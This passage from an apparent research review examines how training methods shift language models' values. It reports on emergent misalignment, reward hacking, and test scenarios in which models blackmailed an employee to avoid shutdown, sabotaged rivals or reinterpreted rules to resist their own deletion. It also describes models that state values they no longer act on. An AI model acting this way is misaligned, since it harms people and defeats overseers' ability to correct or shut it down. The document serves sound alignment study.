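If the razor holds for values, strengthening a value should disturb a model less than reversing one, whichever method the developer uses. If a model gives the honest answer 80% of the time, raising this to 100% requires a divergence of at least ln(1/0.8) = 0.22. If it calls exam cheating "creative" 1% of the time, raising that to 100% requires at least ln(1/0.01) = 4.6. However, forgetting in these experiments means lower benchmark scores, and a model could keep those scores while its concept of cheating changed.

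### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that its training examples don't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose example answers contained security holes without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. In some of these answers, it argued that AI should enslave humans.

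The broad effect disappeared when users in the training data explained that they needed insecure code for a security class. The code in the answers was the same, so its security holes alone could not have caused the effect. The effect apparently depended on what the answers implied about the character of the assistant that gave them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after this kind of training. One feature that became more active also responded to text about morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned model give fewer of them. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the fine-tuned model's original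 behaviour.

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) asked why training a model on a narrow bad habit doesn't teach it only that habit. They trained a model to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise, but only by penalising changes in its answers on other subjects. For the same amount of change in the weights, behaving badly in general fitted the training examples better than giving only bad medical advice. If the model already represents a malicious character, using that character in every answer may take less change than learning when to use it.

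None of this requires damage to the concepts of good and bad. To choose harmful answers on many subjects, a model has to be able to tell which answers are harmful. The honesty vector that Herbster and colleagues tested still worked after training on risky financial data had made a model less honest. Training seems to have changed which existing representations guide the model's answers, and the effect spread because many answers depend on the same ones. A good value could spread in the same way, which might suit a developer who wanted the model to be kinder in general.

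Reinforcement learning can have this effect too. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks to earn reward. The model then behaved badly in unrelated situations as well. When the researchers wrote in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the bad behaviour spread much less. So a training method may not preserve a model's values even if its benchmark scores hold up.

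### When changing one value moves others

In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) tried to measure spillover across a set of values. They used a language model to generate 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries, with 29,568 actions that express or suppress values in Schwartz's theory. Models rated the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention on one value. The interventions were prompts with two to eight examples for four models, plus supervised fine-tuning and preference training for Qwen3 4B.

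One example is set at a crowded community health fair. Before the intervention, the model guides families to the services and offers to watch their children. After prompts meant to suppress the value of power, it stands back and leaves the families to manage on their own. The developer might have wanted a less domineering model, but this one is also less helpful. (Chen and Shen chose their examples for large changes, so this one isn't typical.)

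Chen and Shen calculate how strongly the shifts in each pair of values correlate across scenes. They square these correlations, add them up, take the square root of the sum, and divide it by the square root of the number of values, which is 10. They call the result the system-level tax. They also divide the average shift in each other value by the shift in the target value. Both measures are needed because correlations would not detect a value falling by the same amount in every scene, even if the fall were large.

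The tax hardly depended on how far the target value moved, staying between 0.09 and 0.15 in the main prompting experiments. Prompts against hedonism moved the target by 0.83 in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and by only 0.02 in one run with GPT-4o mini, but the tax was nearly the same (0.13 and 0.14). The correlations between values were also small. By the formula, the tax would be at least 1 if it included each value's perfect correlation with itself, so the reported figures must leave these out. A tax of 0.12 then corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.04 between two values. Chen and Shen don't report how large a tax chance alone would produce.

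The training results for Qwen3 4B, averaged over several points in training, were also mixed. A positive gain means that the target value moved in the intended direction:

| Intended change | Gain, supervised | Tax, supervised | Gain, preference | Tax, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less power | −0.011 | 0.118 | 0.093 | 0.135 |
| More security | −0.118 | 0.101 | −0.148 | 0.121 |
| Less stimulation | 0.253 | 0.110 | 0.081 | 0.111 |

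Chen and Shen conclude that supervised fine-tuning produces larger gains than the other method, with modest degradation. This holds for the value of stimulation, but supervised fine-tuning did not reduce the value of power at all, and both methods moved security in the wrong direction.

The study counts every shared movement toward the tax, whether or not people would make the same connection. It also reports that the values with the highest tax tend to lie close together on Schwartz's circle, so some of the movement may not be damage. The ratings record only the model's judgments, so they can't show whether its concepts changed.

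### Keeping values outside the model

If knowledge and values share weights, a developer could protect the knowledge by putting the values in a separate model. Chen and colleagues did this with VISA, which keeps the base model frozen and rewrites its answers. One component scores an answer on Schwartz's ten values. Another turns an instruction, such as to put more weight on tradition, into a change in those scores. A third rewrites the answer to match the new scores.

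The rewriter is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning. One part of its reward is the cosine similarity between the rewritten answer's value scores and the target scores. The other part measures whether the original and rewritten answers imply each other, to discourage the rewriter from adding or losing facts. Cosine similarity depends on the proportions between scores and not their size, so scores of (0.2, 0.1) match a target of (0.8, 0.4) perfectly. The reward therefore does not require the rewriter to express a value at the target strength.

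Chen and colleagues compared VISA with the untrained Qwen model and with larger commercial models that received the task as a prompt. Higher is better in both columns:

| Method | Meaning preserved | Match to target values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 0.234 | 0.674 |
| VISA | 0.873 | 0.708 |
| GPT-4o mini, simple prompt | 0.841 | 0.694 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.783 | 0.709 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 0.651 | 0.746 |
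| Gemini 3 Pro, detailed rules | 0.493 | 0.759 |

VISA preserved the meaning best, but several prompted models matched the target values better. In another comparison, training the rewriter by reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning and two kinds of preference training on both goals. VISA has an advantage because the tests closely resemble the rewards it was trained on. The main comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, the unchanged original answer, which would preserve the meaning perfectly and might match the target values fairly well when the requested change is small.

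A second experiment used VISA's rewriter to prepare training data, so the base model did change. Chen and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on seemingly neutral subjects such as mathematics, medicine and law shifted models' values, so they looked for a wording of mathematics examples that would reduce the shift. In Qwen3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 52.2% to 57.7%, with a value drift of 0.077. With the rewritten examples, accuracy was 57.6% and the drift was 0.044. The wording of training examples can affect a model's values even when the subject has nothing to do with them.

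Freezing the base model and training a separate rewriter to edit its answers leaves the base model's concepts unchanged, but the base model doesn't acquire the value. Suppose a user asks whether to tell a client about a mistake, and the base model recommends hiding it. A more honest assistant would recommend telling the client. The rewriter loses reward for changing the content, so training encourages it to keep the advice and make only the wording more candid. If the assistant can also act, for example by sending emails or moving money, the base model may choose an action before there is any answer to rewrite.

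The rewriter has no fixed values of its own either, since it follows whichever ten scores it receives. One could still say that the system as a whole has the value, just as a newspaper can have an editorial line that some of its reporters reject. This works well enough when the developer mainly cares about how answers sound. To check whether a model has learned a value, one could adapt the oven tests for implanted facts and give the model a practical problem where the value should affect the solution but nobody mentions it. VISA's base model would solve that problem exactly as it did before.

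## Teaching values through documents and reasons

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad habit can make it behave badly in general. Developers want good behaviour to spread as easily, so that a model acts well in situations its training didn't cover. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that training on examples of good behaviour did little to achieve this unless the examples also showed why the behaviour was right.

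In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, an AI that handles office email reads that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle up to 96% of the time.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account, describes how the company tried to fix this. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it took them 22% of the time on average.

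### Examples with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first generated scenarios much like the test and collected about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted. Training on these transcripts, which totalled 30 million tokens, lowered the rate of misconduct only to 15%, although every one showed the right behaviour.

The researchers then gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the responses, telling it to think about its role, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training, so the trained model learned only from the resulting responses. This method lowered misconduct to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens.

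The model behaved well in both sets of transcripts. In one response written without the instructions, an AI that inspects damaged fishing boats could sabotage a faster rival. It mostly discusses its goals and the rival's safety record, then declines in a sentence or two. In a response written with them, an AI that could falsify performance data considers its duty to be open, the rules against tampering and the proper way to object to an unfair comparison. (These are explanations in the response itself. The training data contained no hidden reasoning.)

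In the most efficient training data, the user rather than the AI faces a dilemma and asks for advice. In one conversation, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure and explains what the decision should depend on. Training on 3 million tokens of such conversations worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens in which the AI itself was tempted.

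Training on the advice also gave the best overall result on a broader automated test of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the imitation temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of a general value, because Anthropic had trained it on the imitation temptations too.

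Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but their data also differed in quality. As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude compared each response with the relevant part of Anthropic's guidelines and rewrote it to fit them better. Without this step, misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. The unrewritten responses were already thoughtful advice, written under instructions to follow the guidelines, so giving reasons was not enough. Better writing or closer agreement with the guidelines could also explain part of the earlier drop from 15% to 3%. A cleaner experiment would delete the explanations from the best responses, keep the decisions, and train a model on the result.

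They lowered misconduct further with a method that has little to do with reasons. During training, they put an instruction to stop at nothing in front of well-behaved responses. This works like preventative steering in reverse. The instruction pushes the model away from good behaviour, so training has to change the weights more to produce it.

### Changing what pretraining taught

Anthropic calls its guidelines for its models a constitution. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it expects Claude to use human concepts by default because Claude learned from so much human text. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesized that blackmail by models came from pretraining, the original training to predict text, so they tried to teach the constitution through synthetic document fine-tuning.

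They attribute this to gaps in the situations that safety training covers. Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 used almost entirely chats in which the model had no tools. When given an inbox and threatened with shutdown, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as stories about AI often go. It would have learned from science fiction to expect an AI that fights back.

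Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied mainly to the Claude character. Misconduct also kept falling during reinforcement learning, which is evidence against the idea that Anthropic had accidentally rewarded it. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other test scenarios.

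To produce documents about the constitution, Claude listed about 100 types of text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided them into several thousand subtypes. It drafted several documents for each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude revised them. Another step filtered out documents that didn't fit the constitution. Some of the documents deliberately criticized the constitution. The most effective ones imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might in an essay about their country's constitution.

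The researchers also added about 12,000 stories that narrate what an AI character thinks and feels as it sets boundaries or copes with criticism. Adding the stories reduced misconduct by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. (The starting rate was so high because these experiments used a base model with only a little ordinary chat training.)

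The comparison model was trained without the documents, and it wasn't given the same values through a steering vector or a weight edit. The result therefore can't show whether documents do less harm than those methods. Kutasov and colleagues describe document training as an effective way to update representations from pretraining, but they measured only the model's answers and actions. So the stories may have changed the model's concept of an AI, or they may only have made it more likely to play the part of a well-behaved AI.

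They compared documents with conversations that contained the same information. Documents were better at teaching the model what the constitution says, and slightly better on open-ended questions about its values. They suggest that documents mostly teach a model facts, whereas a chat in which the assistant states a new fact may also teach it that the assistant makes things up. Slocum and colleagues found no such gap for false facts when the model also trained on the user's turns, so the gap may come partly from which words the model was trained on.

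The experimental models that remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the constitution. But larger document sets improved both scores, so the correlation could arise even if remembering the constitution did nothing to prevent blackmail.

More tellingly, the models gave answers closer to the constitution when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap. Like Williams's anthropologist, the models seem to have learned the values better than they adopted them.

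### The same preferences for different reasons

Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program isolated the effect of reasons more directly. Their method, Model Spec Midtraining, adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning on examples of behaviour. In this stage, the model trains on generated memos, reports and blog posts that discuss its model spec, a document like Anthropic's constitution.

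The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained two identical models on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. One model's documents attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other's attributed them to a concern for affordability. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on the same preferences. Afterwards, the first model took more pro-American positions on policy, and the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion.

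Because the examples were identical, the difference must have come from the documents. The documents had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, and mentioning the two together wasn't enough. This is better evidence that reasons matter than Anthropic's transcripts are, since a general difference in writing quality would hardly explain why one model moved towards patriotism and the other towards cheap art.

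The fine-tuning on cheese did not cover fashion or policy, so the models must have connected the taught value to concepts they already had. The fine-tuning could still have damaged those concepts. For example, a model could prefer affordable clothes but have become worse at judging which clothes are affordable.

The main safety experiment used scenarios in which an AI learns that it will be shut down and can respond with blackmail, spying or theft of data. The table shows the average rate of misconduct, including the results of Deliberative Alignment, a method from OpenAI:

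| Model | Before | Deliberative Alignment | Model Spec Midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |

Li and colleagues found that specs explaining the values behind their rules generalised better than lists of rules. Given only rules, models tended to reinterpret them to excuse misconduct, for example by arguing that a rule meant to prevent irreversible actions applied to their own deletion. Concrete guidance also worked better than a general principle such as behaving like an ethical human. The study covered only one kind of misconduct and did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

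An independent group found weaker generalisation. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. Under a charter, the clerk must favour the qualified crews that have had the least work that year, whatever they charge. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned the models on examples involving five of the charter's seven clauses.

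All the models, including control models that had never read about the charter, learned the five clauses. On the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters) and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. Much of this gain depended on examples inside the documents. When the researchers replaced documents that showed clerks applying those two clauses with general descriptions of clerks who follow them, the gain shrank in both models. Some of the apparent learning from principles may therefore be learning from examples in a different format.

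### Whether the values last

A developer usually keeps training a model after teaching it a value. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had already been trained on documents about the constitution. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better than the others throughout.

That is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether documents could prevent the broader misconduct that learning to cheat can cause. It trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described cheating on programming tasks as compatible with good values, because it helps developers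 find flaws. The documents didn't prevent the misconduct. Similar wording in the training prompts had helped in experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, so a model may use an explanation in its prompt more readily than one from documents it was trained on earlier.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added texts about AI during pretraining and then gave every model identical post-training. The model trained on extra texts about well-behaved AIs still misbehaved at a rate of 9%, compared with 34% for an ordinary model. A model trained on extra texts about misbehaving AIs also misbehaved less than the ordinary one, though the improvement was smaller. If documents simply taught a model what to expect of an AI, those texts should have increased its misbehavior. Perhaps post-training can suppress misconduct more easily when the model already represents it clearly.

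Taught values lasted less well in small experiments on compassion for animals. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B either on documents about compassion or on questions with compassionate answers. On ANIMA, a test of moral reasoning about animals, the document-trained model scored 76.8% and the question-trained model 40.4%. After both were trained on 5,000 ordinary chat examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, so the documents' advantage had almost disappeared. The comparison was unfair because the documents supplied 27 times as many tokens about compassion. The question-trained model's score also rose during training unrelated to animals, so ANIMA must partly measure how well a model answers questions.

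Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh then asked whether the subject of the later training matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), they took a Llama 3.1 8B that had already trained on 3,000 documents about compassion and trained it further on either general helpfulness or coding. For each subject, they tried supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and reinforcement learning on 1,500. The model's ANIMA score was 60.2% before any of this. Afterwards it was:

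| Subject of later training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 35.7% | 15.4% |
| Coding | 65.2% | 30.3% |

When asked about wild horses overrunning a ranch, the model fine-tuned on helpfulness recommended culling them and gave a budget for shooting them from the air. The model fine-tuned on coding also suggested culling, but it noted that horses are difficult to kill humanely and described fertility control and adoption.

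Seawell and colleagues say that helpfulness training pushed compassion below the level of the base model. But their base model had already been trained on the documents, so the drop shows only that the model lost some of what it had gained from them. They did not test a Llama that had never been trained on the documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had tested one on an earlier version of ANIMA, where it scored 10.2%, or 17% to 20% after ordinary fine-tuning. If the two versions are roughly comparable, a score of 35.7% means that a good part of the documents' effect remained.

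Coding data preserved the value only in supervised fine-tuning. With reinforcement learning, the score halved, though it stayed above the score for helpfulness. That comparison is also less controlled, because coding and helpfulness used different reward models (the models that score answers during training). Both reward models had learned from human preferences, which may explain why even coding lowered the score. *Where do LLM values come from* tracked Olmo 3 7B's values through training and found that they changed a lot during supervised fine-tuning and preference training but little during reinforcement learning, where the rewards came from answers a program could check. Preference training weakened some of the safety-related values that supervised fine-tuning had strengthened.

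The studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Anthropic's later training rewarded something close to the taught value, while the helpfulness training that followed the animal documents rewarded answers that didn't need to mention animals. Anthropic's largest document sets also had more than 300 million tokens, while the animal document sets had a few million. Nobody has yet trained one model on one set of documents and varied only whether the later training supports the value, ignores it or opposes it.

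### Erased or suppressed

A lower score could mean that later training erased the value or that the model still has it but no longer acts on it. Seawell and colleagues write in one place that helpfulness training overwrites representations of moral reasoning, and in another that it may have suppressed compassion without destroying it. They did not examine the model's representations.

Some of their results point to a third explanation, that the answers simply got worse. Two of the 20 responses they inspected from the model fine-tuned on helpfulness were partly incoherent. ANIMA also includes control questions, which test whether a model extends moral concern to things that can't plausibly feel anything. A model that had only become less compassionate should do better on these, because it would extend concern to fewer things. But the helpfulness model's score fell from 56% to 22%, while the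 model fine-tuned on coding scored 78%. (All three figures are multiples of a ninth, so there were probably three control questions, each asked three times.) Shorter answers could also lower the main score, because ANIMA gives credit for raising considerations that the user didn't ask about.

Researchers could test whether the helpfulness training erased the model's compassion or only suppressed it by retraining the model on a few compassionate answers, as Jain and colleagues did with their counting models. If it relearned to give such answers faster than a Llama never trained on the documents, some of what it learned from them must have survived. Researchers could also insert activations from the model as it was before the helpfulness training and check whether the compassionate answers returned.

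The trading-clerk experiment provides better evidence of suppression. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show whether the clerk cared about fairness or profit. They then tested the model on cases where the clerk had to choose between the required crew and the cheapest one. A model that had also been trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and one that had been trained on text about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. But when 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, favoured profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

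The 164 examples could outweigh 190 million tokens of documents because they were the only examples that distinguished the two motives, and all of them favoured profit. The other 98% fit both motives equally well. Suppose the documents left the model with odds of 9 to 1 that a clerk follows the charter, and a clerk who doesn't is ten times as likely to make each profit-seeking choice. Two such choices would change the odds to 9 to 100. Fine-tuning doesn't literally work like this, but a person would also stop believing the handbook after watching a colleague put profit first 164 times.

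In conversation, the model that now chose profit still recited the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. Baines and colleagues saw a similar result when they used reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks to train a smaller Gemma model that reasons before it answers. Its reasoning often included the charter's rules, sometimes quoting phrases it could have seen only in the documents, but it then picked the cheapest crew. A developer who tested these models only by asking about their values could easily have missed the change.

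Whether this counts as erasing a value depends on whether the value was the model's knowledge of the principle, which survived, or its tendency to act on it, which mostly didn't. The charter may still have had some influence on the model's choices. After the 164 examples, the model followed the charter less often as the fair crew became more expensive, whereas price had made little difference before. A clerk that had lost the charter entirely would take the cheapest crew however small the saving. This looks more like the result of Ji's edit to the workshop model, which only reduced the weight on a promise. However, a clerk that chose only on price might produce the same pattern by making more mistakes when two crews cost nearly the same, and Baines and colleagues ran most of their settings only once.
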